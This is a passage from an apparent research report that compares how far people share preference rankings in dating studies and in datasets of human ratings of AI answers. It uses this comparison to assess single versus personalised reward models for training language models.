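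Both methods behind those shared policies learned directly from pairwise preferences, one of them through Nash learning, and neither used a Bradley–Terry reward model. The harm therefore came from giving everybody the same mixture of coffees, and replacing the single score with a better voting rule wouldn't have prevented it. The researchers deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average, so the study shows that such harm occurs but not how common it is.

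A random choice did much worse in their other study, which used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated the answers while playing sixteen personas with different ages, education, technical backgrounds and tastes in writing. For the worst-off group, the ratio was 1.74 for a random choice and about 1.35 for the shared policies. Brodkey and colleagues attribute this partly to two wrong answers, which a random choice picked a third of the time. Even people with unusual tastes gain from a shared policy if it mainly steers them away from errors. However, the personas were simulated, and real people may disagree in other ways.

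*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that the harm accumulates because someone can be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once. How many people this affects depends on whether these preferences are correlated. If 30 percent of users are in the minority on each of the three and the preferences are independent, fewer than 3 percent are in the minority on all three, but 66 percent are in the minority on at least one. If the same people tend to be in the minority each time, fewer users are affected, but the harm to each of them is greater.

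### The case for a single score

A developer may have good reasons to use one score even when raters differ. The developer may need a common standard of truth or safety, and a system that doesn't know who is asking can't tailor its answers. Halpern and colleagues note that personalised answers can also narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Giving more weight to strong feelings would help the students who need Pell Grants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

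Borda count can be defended as a way to find compromises. In the summary example, medium summaries give every type 1 unit more utility than their least favourite length would. Long summaries give type A 4 units more and the other two types no gain. A developer might reasonably prefer the medium summaries despite their lower average utility. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and report the standard criticism that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

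But Borda count doesn't reliably protect people from answers they strongly dislike, as the offensive answer shows. Its compromise can also change with the sampling shares, which developers may have chosen for unrelated reasons. Raters can manipulate it too. Someone who wants long summaries to win can help by choosing short over medium, even if they prefer medium, because this lowers the Borda count of medium, the strongest rival.

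Shirali and colleagues treat how to combine preferences as a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. A developer could make that choice openly by fitting a reward function for each type of rater, averaging the functions with chosen weights, and training on the result. The finished system would still use one score, and people could argue about the weights. Shirali and colleagues also warn against treating the resulting policy as a statement of what the population wants.

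Pooling can settle such questions without anyone deciding them. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on the whole, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4 percent of the prompts, the model trained on helpfulness for 52 percent, and the model trained on both for 25 percent. That compromise came from fitting one score to a roughly equal mix of the two sets of labels.

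## How far daters share a ranking

How much a single score loses depends largely on how far people agree. Dating is a natural place to measure agreement because Becker's result assumes a shared ranking of partners. Existing couples are weak evidence of such a ranking, but dating sites and speed-dating events record whom each person wanted to meet. Some researchers have found a clear hierarchy of desirability in these records, though this doesn't necessarily mean that nearly everyone ranks partners the same way.

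### A hierarchy in four cities

Bruch and Newman (2018), in *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets*, analysed messages between men and women on a popular free dating site in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle during January 2014. Most people received a handful of first messages at most, but a few received far more. The most popular person, a 30-year-old woman in New York, received 1,504, an average of about one every half hour. If everyone's tastes were independent and everyone was equally visible on the site, the counts would have been much closer together. So users must agree to some extent about who is attractive.

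To rank the users, Bruch and Newman used PageRank, a method that Sergey Brin and Larry Page developed for web search. A message raises the recipient's score by more if the sender is desirable, and by less if the sender writes to many people. Person i's score is

xᵢ = 1 + 0.85 · Σ xⱼ / nⱼ

where the sum runs over everyone who contacted i, and nⱼ is the number of people that sender j contacted. Men sent over 80 percent of first messages, so Bruch and Newman counted replies as contacts too, because they reveal more about whom women are interested in.

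The resulting hierarchies were similar across the four cities. In each, for example, the average woman's desirability fell from age 18 to 60, while men's peaked at around 50. On average, men wrote to women 26 percent further up the rankings than themselves, and women wrote to men 23 percent further up. The higher people aimed, the less likely they were to get a reply.

But PageRank produces a ranking whatever people prefer. Suppose six men write only to Ana and four write only to Bea, and neither woman replies. Nobody has contacted the men, so each has a score of 1. Ana's score is 1 + 0.85 × 6 = 6.1 and Bea's is 1 + 0.85 × 4 = 4.4. Ana ranks higher, although four of the ten men prefer Bea. If men in every city divided in the same way, every city would have the same hierarchy. The similarity between cities therefore shows that demand follows a stable pattern, but not that individuals share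 a ranking. Bruch and Newman say the hierarchy reflects "total demand for each person in the market".

They also acknowledge that their method partly builds in the tendency to write to higher-ranked people, since people who receive many messages usually rank highly. A more informative result is that users most commonly wrote to people of about their own rank. If everyone shared a ranking and didn't mind rejection, they would all have written to the people at the top. Users may prefer people at their own level, or they may share a ranking and aim lower to improve their chances, and we can't tell which from the hierarchy.

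### What popularity at speed-dating events measures

Kurzban and Weeden (2005), in *HurryDate*, made a stronger claim about agreement, concluding that "generally agreed-upon mate values" drove speed daters' choices more than a preference for similar partners did. They studied 10,526 people who had paid to attend events run by a company called HurryDate. At each event, about 25 men and 25 women met one another for three minutes at a time and recorded whom they wanted to contact again.

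Their main evidence was that a few attributes predicted popularity. A woman's body mass index, age, self-rated facial attractiveness and racial similarity to the men, together with two characteristics of the men she met, explained 34 percent of the variation in how often men said yes to her. A similar set of attributes explained 18 percent of the variation in how often women said yes to a man. People tended to choose partners of their own race and of similar relative height, but these effects were small.

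However, explaining popularity is different from explaining individual choices. A woman's popularity is the share of men who said yes to her, which largely averages out the men's personal tastes. The events also grouped people by age, typically 25 to 35 or 35 to 45, so a preference for partners of one's own age could hardly show. Kurzban and Weeden could detect personal taste only if it was related to something they had measured about the person choosing. If some men liked talkative women and others liked quiet ones, they would have missed the difference unless something in the survey predicted it.

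Their published figures allow a rough estimate of how much daters' choices had in common. Men said yes to the average woman 49 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between women. A single yes-or-no decision with that average has a variance of 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25, and the variance between women is 0.22², or about 0.048. Differences between women therefore account for about 19 percent of the variation in men's decisions. The same calculation gives 20 percent for women's decisions about men. Both figures fall to about 16 percent after allowing for chance variation from meeting only 25 people. The rest reflects personal taste, random error and differences in how choosy people are.

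### Preferences estimated from first contacts

Hitsch and colleagues estimated how preferences vary with the chooser. They studied 3,004 men and 2,783 women in Boston and San Diego who used a dating site over three and a half months in 2003. Men sent a first email to 12.7 percent of the women whose profiles they viewed, and women sent one to 8.2 percent of the men whose profiles they viewed.

The model assumes that a man writes to a woman if he would value a match with her above his own minimum standard. If U(m, w) is the value that man m's and woman w's attributes predict, and c_m is his standard, then

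P(m writes to w) = σ(U(m, w) − c_m)

This is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model, except that the man compares a woman with a threshold instead of with another woman. More importantly, U depends on who is choosing, unlike a reward score. One part of U weights the woman's attributes the same way for every man. The distance terms depend on how far her attributes are from his. Further terms cover combinations, such as both having children or sharing a religion.

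Age shows how the distance terms create disagreement. For men, each year of a woman's age lowers her value by 0.0598. If she is younger than he is, the distance term also subtracts 0.005 times the square of the age gap. Other things equal, a man's ideal partner is therefore about six years younger than he is. A 30-year-old man would prefer a woman of 24 to one of 44, and a 50-year-old would prefer the woman of 44. Without the distance terms, both men would prefer the younger woman. A site's hierarchy could therefore show women's average desirability falling with age, even though many of its men would rank particular women in a different order.

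Users agreed much more on other attributes. Men and women both preferred better-looking partners, and a user's own income made little difference to how they valued a partner's income. Both tended to prefer partners with a level of education similar to their own.

Hitsch and colleagues then simulated who would match with whom. They drew a random term for every possible couple to represent the part of attraction that the attributes didn't predict. They used the results to rank everyone's potential partners, ran Gale and Shapley's procedure, and repeated all of this 100 times. The simulated partners' ages had a correlation of 0.70, the same as for pairs who had exchanged contact details on the site. This tested the estimates, because Hitsch and colleagues had made them using only first contacts.

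To compare the simulations with marriages, they reweighted the users to match the age, education and ethnicity of the two cities' populations. The table gives correlations between partners' attributes. The ranges for height and looks come from earlier studies of couples.

| | Married couples | Full simulation | Without the random term | Without the distance terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
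| Height | 0.31–0.63 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Looks | 0.34–0.54 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Education | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Income | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Removing the distance terms leaves only the preferences everyone shares and the random term. Almost all the sorting then disappears, and the correlation between partners' ages falls from 0.73 to 0.09. In this model, couples resemble each other because people want similar partners, not because everyone competes for the same ones.

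Users could agree a lot even if partners' single attributes are only weakly correlated. Under a shared ranking, partners would have similar overall ranks, but one might get there through looks and the other through income. The exercise shows what makes couples similar, not how much people agree about who is attractive.

Simulated competition for partners on the dating site gives more direct evidence. The average man matched with a woman 36 places below his first choice, and the average woman with a man 28 places below hers. With about 1,500 people on each side, the average would be about 750 places if all the men ranked the women identically and all the women ranked the men identically. So the estimated preferences are very far from a universal ranking.

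The figures of 36 and 28 probably make tastes look more varied than they are, though. They cover only users who had found at least one match on the site, and these users may have been more popular than average. The model also leaves out attributes that Hitsch and colleagues couldn't measure. For instance, users could read each other's essay answers, but the researchers couldn't use them in the analysis. If every man liked a woman's witty profile, that appeal would be part of a shared ranking, but the simulation draws the random term separately for each man and so treats it as personal taste.

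### The vertical share of attraction

When several people judge the same partners, researchers can measure agreement without listing the attributes behind it. Herrenbrueck, Xia and colleagues (2018) did this in *Smart-Dating in Speed-Dating*, using data on 350 Northwestern University undergraduates who went on 2,050 four-minute dates. After each date, the students rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to say yes to their partner. After the event, they made their actual decisions online.

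Herrenbrueck and colleagues estimated the vertical share in two ways. First, they fitted a model to the decisions. In the model, a person's attraction to a partner is the partner's attractiveness, which everyone agrees on, plus an attraction specific to the pair. People say yes when this total is above a threshold, which is higher for more attractive people. The model fitted the decisions best with a vertical share of about one third.

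For the second, they averaged the ratings that each student received. The variance of these averages was 32 percent of the variance of all the ratings. This share overstates agreement, because each average covers only 9 to 13 ratings and so includes some chance variation. If students had agreed on nothing, averages of 11 ratings would still have given a share of about 9 percent. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 25 percent. For ratings of physical attractiveness, the corrected figure was 40 percent, so students disagreed substantially even about looks.

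The shared part still had a large effect. Students whose average rating was one standard deviation above the mean were 23 percentage points more likely to get a yes from any given partner. But among the 444 pairs who said yes to each other, partners' average ratings were only weakly correlated, at 0.15. With a complete shared ranking and no search frictions, partners' ranks would be perfectly correlated.

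Daters in the Northwestern and HurryDate data seem to have agreed with each other to a similar extent, although Kurzban and Weeden emphasised the shared part of attraction and Herrenbrueck and colleagues the personal part. In the Northwestern data, the average ratings of the two people on a date explained 23 percent of the variation in yes-or-no decisions. My rough figure for HurryDate is 19 to 20 percent before correcting for chance. A vertical share of one third would produce about these figures, because a yes or no conveys less information than the strength of the attraction behind it.

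The vertical share from ratings also depends on how we treat strict and generous raters. Suppose Ana gives two men 8 and 6, and Bea gives the same men 5 and 3. They agree on the order and the gap, but Herrenbrueck and colleagues count the difference in their standards as disagreement. That difference wouldn't affect a pairwise comparison, because both women would choose the first man. The vertical share for comparisons is therefore likely higher than 25 percent.

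### Agreement fades with acquaintance

In *Relational Mate Value* (2014), Eastwick and Hunt asked 129 students in nine small discussion classes to rate classmates of the opposite sex in the second week of a semester and again in the fourteenth. Each student rated about five classmates on average. Eastwick and Hunt divided the variation in ratings into each rater's generosity, raters' shared view of each classmate, each rater's particular view of each classmate, and error.

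The vertical share is the agreed part of the variation divided by the sum of the agreed and personal parts, leaving out generosity and error. For attractiveness in week 2, the agreed part was 22.3 percent of the total variation and the personal part was 20.2 percent, so the vertical share was 52 percent.

| What students rated | Vertical share, week 2 | Vertical share, week 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness and vitality | 52% | 39% |
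| Popularity with the opposite sex | 50% | 32% |
| Status and resources | 22% | 18% |
| How satisfying a relationship would be | 34% | 26% |
| Values and respect | 19% | 16% |

Students agreed most about looks and popularity, and less about whether someone would make a good partner for them. Eastwick and Hunt measured partner appeal by asking students to imagine being in a relationship with each classmate and to rate statements such as whether the classmate "would be a desirable mate for me". These ratings are closer to what a choice of partner depends on. Their vertical share was about a third in week 2 and a quarter in week 14.

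Agreement fell on all five measures. The decline was statistically significant for the first three measures taken together, but only marginally so for the two about relationships. A group can agree less about attractiveness without anyone's taste changing, because students learn different things about the same classmate. One may have worked with him on a project, while another has only heard him speak in class.

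In another study of long-term acquaintances, Eastwick and Hunt found that the personal part was even larger. Hunt, Eastwick and Finkel (2015), in *Leveling the playing field*, found that assortative matching on attractiveness was weaker among couples who had known each other longer, as we would expect if people who know each other well compete less for the same partners.

Dating sites and speed dates capture first impressions, so they probably show daters agreeing about as much as they ever do. Discussing their own results, Bruch and Newman similarly suggest that hierarchies of desirability may be more pronounced online than offline.

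### Strategy and error

People may also avoid approaching someone they expect to reject them, which could make a shared ranking look like personal taste. Suppose all the men on a site prefer Ana to Bea, but the less popular men write only to Bea because they assume Ana won't reply. A researcher who treats messages as preferences would wrongly conclude that the men disagree.

Hitsch and colleagues tested in two ways whether users avoided attractive people for fear of rejection. First, they divided users into five groups by the attractiveness of their photos. In every group, users were more likely to email more attractive people, so even the least attractive users weren't avoiding the most attractive ones. Second, they estimated each user's chance of getting a reply and added it to the model. That chance had almost no effect on whom people contacted, and including it barely changed the estimated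 preferences. Sending another email takes little effort, and rejection was routine, since 71 percent of men's first emails and 56 percent of women's got no reply.

Herrenbrueck and colleagues also found no sign that students avoided popular partners. When a student rated two people equally, they were slightly more likely to say yes to the one others rated more highly. Fear of rejection should have had the opposite effect. Strategy therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement in these two studies, though it could still explain why the users in Bruch and Newman's data most often wrote to people of about their own rank.

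Random error is harder to rule out. In Hitsch and colleagues' model, the random term could represent tastes that the data don't capture, or mistakes that users correct before they settle on a partner. If it represents mistakes, it shouldn't count as preference. Leaving it out of the simulation brings the correlations for age and education closer to those in real marriages, but makes the correlation for income much too high. It also reduces the number of couples from about 3,240 to 434, and in every run all the Asian men stay single. Treating the whole term as error therefore seems as implausible as treating it all as taste.

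Some evidence suggests that the personal part of attraction is more than error. In the Northwestern study, students who liked a partner more than other students did tended to be liked more by that partner than by others. The correlation was only 0.08, but independent errors would have produced no correlation. The correlation may reflect compatibility, or just a conversation that happened to go well.

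The same data suggest that error could be large. After a small-sample correction, the correlation in the ratings was 0.09, but explaining the students' decisions with the model required a correlation of 0.30. Herrenbrueck and colleagues take this as a sign of considerable error in the ratings. If error explains the whole difference, only about 30 percent of the apparently personal variation in the ratings is real. Removing the rest would raise the vertical share from 25 percent to about 54 percent. This calculation relies heavily on their model being right, but it shows how much an estimate of agreement can depend on how error is treated.

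Eastwick and Hunt removed some of the error by splitting the questions on each topic into two sets and counting inconsistencies between the sets as error. This catches careless answers to single questions, but not a passing mood that affects all of a student's answers. They questioned the same students twice, but the students had got to know each other in between. To measure persistent disagreement, researchers would need people to judge the same partners again without having learned anything new about them.

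### The share depends on who is in the room

The most precise estimates come from students, who are similar in age and education. Herrenbrueck and colleagues point out that the vertical share could be higher or lower in the general population. A wider range of ages might increase the differences in looks that people agree on, but people with more varied lives might differ more in what they want.

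The vertical share depends on the range of options because it measures how much of the total variation comes from common quality. Suppose common quality has a variance of 1 and personal taste a variance of 2, so the vertical share is one third. If daters then choose from a group whose common quality is twice as spread out, the variance of common quality rises to 4 and the vertical share rises to two thirds, even though nobody's tastes have changed. A developer could similarly raise the vertical share for AI answers by adding some obviously bad ones.

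## How far people who rate AI answers share a ranking

Speed daters' ratings of each other had a vertical share of about a quarter. In 2025 the chip maker Nvidia released a large collection of human preferences between AI answers. After Nvidia removed much of the disagreement, the collection scored 0.89 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because of that filtering, the high score doesn't establish that people who compare AI answers agree far more than speed daters do.

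### Agreement before and after filtering

The measure is called quadratic weighted kappa. Raters mark each pair of answers on a scale such as −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Let x and y be two raters' marks for the same pair, and let y′ be a mark for an unrelated pair. Then

κ = 1 − average of (x − y)² / average of (x − y′)²

The formula squares the differences, so a disagreement of four points counts four times as much as one of two points. If all raters use the scale the same way, kappa equals the correlation ρ between two raters' marks. The average in the numerator is then 2s²(1 − ρ) and the one in the denominator is 2s², where s² is the variance of the marks.

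*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia collected over 40,000 pairs of answers and had three to five people judge each pair. Nvidia kept the three labels that agreed most for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. This filtering can produce agreement even when raters choose at random. If five raters each tossed a coin to choose between two answers, at least three would choose the same one, so the three most similar choices would always be unanimous. Wang and colleagues list the filtering among the reasons for the high kappa, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

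An older Nvidia dataset shows how much such steps can matter. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.465 for raters' first scores of how helpful answers were, and 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each annotation. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later analysed the individual labels, including those for pairs that Nvidia had left out because of high disagreement, and found a kappa of 0.389. The related HelpSteer2-Preference collection, which Nvidia filtered in the same way as its 2025 data, has a kappa of 0.878.

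Zhang, Wang and colleagues also studied MultiPref, in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Agreement among the raters, measured by kappa, was 0.268. In 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's, raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

Filtering makes sense if the dissenting raters made mistakes. But filtered labels can't show how far people share a ranking, because filtering removes evidence of disagreement.

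### One scale for dates and answers

A kappa and a vertical share are easier to picture when both are converted into the chance that two people agree on which of two options is better. The conversion below is this report's own calculation.

It assumes that common quality and personal tastes are independent and normally distributed. Each person sees some gap in value between two options picked at random. Two people's gaps have a correlation of v, the vertical share, and the people agree on which option is better if their gaps have the same sign.

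To find the chance of that, picture a random point on a plane with two lines through the centre, at an angle θ to each other where cos θ = v. The point's positions along the two lines stand for the two people's gaps. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, and its two positions have opposite signs in a fraction θ/π of all directions. The chance of agreement is therefore

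1 − arccos(v)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(v)/π

| | Vertical share | Two people agree on a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Speed dates, from ratings | 1/4 | 58% |
| MultiPref, all labels | 0.27 | 59% |
| Speed dates, from a model of decisions | 1/3 | 61% |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 0.39 | 63% |
| For comparison | 2/3 | 73% |

The rows for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 use kappa as the vertical share because both measures reflect how strongly two people's evaluations of the same options are correlated. On this scale, people who rate AI answers agree only slightly more than speed daters do.

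The choice of pairs can distort the comparison, because the vertical share depends on how much the options differ in common quality. If a developer chose pairs in which those differences were half as large, a vertical share of two thirds would fall to one third, and agreement would fall from 73 to 61 percent. The same group of OpenAI's researchers agreed 65 percent of the time on the hardest summary comparisons and 80 percent on the easiest, which correspond to vertical shares of 0.45 and 0.81.

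### Raters who disagree with themselves

Random error also lowers agreement, even between people whose lasting tastes are identical. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an estimate of this error from a small sample. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. A language model wrote both answers, one using notes about the participant's life and preferences and the other without them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent where their first preference had been strong and 59 percent where it had been slight.

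If error is also normally distributed, the correlation between two raters equals the vertical share of their lasting preferences times a rater's correlation with themselves. Dividing by this self-correlation therefore removes the effect of error. By the arcsine formula, self-agreement of 68 percent implies a self-correlation of 0.54, so the vertical share rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for MultiPref and from 0.39 to 0.73 for HelpSteer2. A similar adjustment put the speed-dating share at about 0.54.

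These corrected shares are very uncertain because they use an error rate from ten people who judged a different kind of answer. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate of self-agreement could easily be anywhere from 57 to 79 percent. At 79 percent, the corrected shares would be 0.34 and 0.49. At 57 percent, error alone could explain all the disagreement in both datasets. A firmer estimate would need both rates for the same pairs, as in the repeat-label test that Saravanan and colleagues describe.

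Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters often have no settled preference to report. In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 100, they found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of those cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same routine reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. But a person's ratings can change without affecting which answer they would choose, for example if they rate every answer lower on a bad day.

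Ghafouri and colleagues also found signs that raters' inconsistency doesn't simply average out. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of raters gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

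### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the pairs that raters disagreed on and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
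| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Raters may prefer different answers simply because they understood the request differently. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and neither length is wrong. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's qualities in the first person, and the other printed a command prompt.

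Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not mistakes. The categories support a weaker conclusion, because they describe how the two answers differed, not why each rater chose as they did. Random error could divide raters over a long and a short answer just as opposite tastes could. Some of the causes are also compatible with a shared ranking. Raters might agree about the PostgreSQL server if the prompt were clearer, and about a factual error once somebody pointed it out to them all.

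Much of this disagreement doesn't show in the fitted scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested Skywork, a publicly available reward model, on MultiPref. On pairs where raters agreed, it gave the higher-scoring answer an average 84 percent chance of winning. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the figure was still 76 percent. A wide gap between two scores is therefore poor evidence that raters saw a large difference between the answers, or that they agreed about it.

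### Two datasets that record who chose what

The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets both record who made each choice, so researchers can use them to study individual taste. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment and compared it with PRISM.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
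| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

PRISM's participants came from 75 countries and held live conversations with 21 language models, often about values. Only one person judged the answers to each prompt, so researchers can't directly compare two people's judgments of the same pair of answers. They have to infer differences in taste from choices between different pairs.

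Community Alignment's raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and chose the best of four answers to each prompt. They wrote some of the prompts themselves, and the others were set in advance so that many people would judge the same answers.

Its designers also changed how they produced the answers. Developers usually sample candidates independently, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that such candidates tend to express similar values. They had 21 language models answer 60 everyday prompts and placed the answers on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. Nearly all the English answers were secular and self-expressive, a combination that matched only 41 percent of the people surveyed. A religious rater who sees four secular answers to a prompt about grief can't show a preference for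 a religious one. Raters may then seem to share a ranking because the answers never differ in the ways that would divide them.

For Community Alignment, a single model was therefore prompted to write several answers at once that represented diverse values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this method on PRISM's prompts, using a language model to choose the answer closest to a given set of values. Models fine-tuned on those choices beat the original model in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. When the choices were among PRISM's own answers, the rate was close to chance.

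Their survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries found that people differed widely in the values they preferred in answers. Some of that spread must be chance, because each person judged only 20 prompts. If about seven of those prompts covered each dimension, the scores of people who chose at random among traditional, balanced and secular answers would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

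### Splitting a reward into shared and personal parts

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used both datasets to test whether learning a rater's own taste helps to predict that rater's choices. They started with Skywork, which turns each prompt and answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, before computing a score. They left the embeddings unchanged and learned new ways to score them. Rater u's reward for answer y to prompt x is

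r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

Here e(x, y) is the embedding. Each column of V is a direction in the embedding space, which might correspond to a trait such as formality, and the weights determine how much each direction counts. The weights w̄ are the same for everyone, and δ_u is rater u's deviation from them. Training fits all of these to the raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, with penalties that discourage large weights. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single score for all raters, so researchers can measure what the personal deviations add.

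For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues used 200 raters who had judged answers in English. The median rater had judged 225 pairs. Skywork's original score put the chosen answer first in 64.0 percent of the pairs held back for testing, and the new model raised this accuracy by 3.0 percentage points. The entire gain came from the part of the reward that all raters shared, since removing the personal parts changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

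Removing the penalty on personal deviations, which could have hidden a real effect, made no difference. The personal deviations also didn't help for the raters with the most data, including 37 with at least 250 pairs. Eldagla and colleagues then learned only a personal deviation for each of 60 people whose choices they had not used in training. Accuracy was 0.012 lower than with the shared score alone when they used five pairs per person, and 0.005 lower when they used 50.

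PRISM showed no gain from the personal parts either. A reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a reward fitted to somebody else did. The shared score was more accurate than Skywork's original score, at 0.633 compared with 0.590 in a single split of the data.

A method that can't detect personal taste would give the same results, so Eldagla and colleagues checked whether theirs could find tastes they had planted. They simulated 60 people with different tastes, some of whom disagreed about 37 percent of the distinct pairs. A single shared reward predicted 52 percent of their choices, and personal rewards predicted 91 percent. The researchers also altered PRISM's embeddings to create two groups with opposite tastes, using only 15 pairs per person. Test accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83.

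The planted tastes were strong and simple, however, and the researchers placed them in the embeddings, so the embeddings were guaranteed to contain the information needed to find them. Real people's tastes may depend on features that Skywork's embeddings represent poorly. Skywork learned to produce one score for everybody, so it may have kept little information about qualities that some raters like and others dislike. Eldagla and colleagues say they could have missed preferences that were weaker or encoded differently.

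The data have limits too. PRISM had a median of only 15 test pairs per person. The Community Alignment sample excluded everyone who had judged answers in other languages, which removed most of the dataset's cultural range. Its raters had also gone through training and attention checks, which may have made their choices more alike.

Another test split 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves. A shared score learned from one half predicted 67.0 percent of the other half's choices, and a score learned from that other half predicted 67.2 percent. As with OpenAI's groups of raters, this shows that the averages of two similar groups match, which can happen whether or not individuals share a ranking. The match was much weaker across datasets. The shared score learned from PRISM predicted only 59.8 percent of choices in Community Alignment, fewer than Skywork's original score did. The common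 ranking therefore depends on which people and prompts a developer pools.

### Studies that found gains from personal rewards

Other researchers have reported that personal rewards work well. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used the low-rank approach on which Eldagla and colleagues built. It learns a few basic reward functions from everyone's choices, and each person's reward is a weighted average of them. For a new person it only has to learn the weights, so it needs few comparisons. The table gives the share of held-out choices that each method predicted.

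| Raters | Single reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 1,286 PRISM participants | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Simulated users with very diverse tastes | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Simulated users with similar tastes | 93.2% | 96.0% |

The largest gain for real people is on PRISM, but a bug makes it hard to interpret. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe put brackets and quotation marks around rejected answers but not around chosen ones. A reward model could therefore identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. Fixing the bug reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than Skywork's original score. Eldagla and colleagues add that, according to private correspondence with LoRe's developers, the bug affected the published figures.

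It is unclear how much of the published gain the bug explains. LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM was 71 percent, far below 98 percent. The single reward reached only 62.5 percent, though it should have benefited too if the same formatting clue had been present for it. With the corrected code, LoRe did worse than Skywork's original score on Community Alignment, by 0.032. LoRe correctly predicted 99.5 percent of the choices it had trained on but only 61 percent of new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the training data.

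Eldagla and colleagues didn't rerun the Reddit experiment, so its result is better evidence that real raters have tastes a model can learn. But LoRe's advantage halved, from 5.6 percentage points to 2.8, when each worker in the training group supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100, mostly because the single reward improved. Part of LoRe's advantage may therefore come from how the two methods perform when data is scarce. The workers had labelled an average of about 4,000 pairs each, so a test with far more data per person is possible.

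The simulated users in the table are weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models. They have perfectly stable tastes and never make mistakes. They also chose between the answers they rated best and worst out of eight, which probably explains why even the single reward predicted 86 percent of the choices of very diverse users. These experiments show that LoRe can learn different tastes when they exist in this form, but not that people have such tastes.

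Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also describe each person's reward as a weighted combination of shared functions. Their method needs several people to judge the same pair of answers. PRISM lacks such data, so they used language models to simulate its participants and fill in the missing choices. On this data and a second simulated dataset, personal rewards predicted preferences much better than a single reward did.

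Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their system with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, from which the system learned their preferences, and then 15 more between GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to them. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 57 to 77 percent). But the test did not compare these versions with answers adapted to the volunteers' average preferences. If nearly all the volunteers liked more concise answers, for example, they could have preferred the adapted versions even if those versions reflected no differences between individuals.

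In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) extracted many scoring directions from pooled comparisons without knowing who made them. One direction picked the better answer in 96 percent of test pairs about humour, compared with 69 percent for an ordinary single score. The test categories represented users with different priorities. The result shows that answers differ in ways that one score handles badly, but it does not show whether people disagree about those differences.

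### When taste is absent and when it is hard to learn

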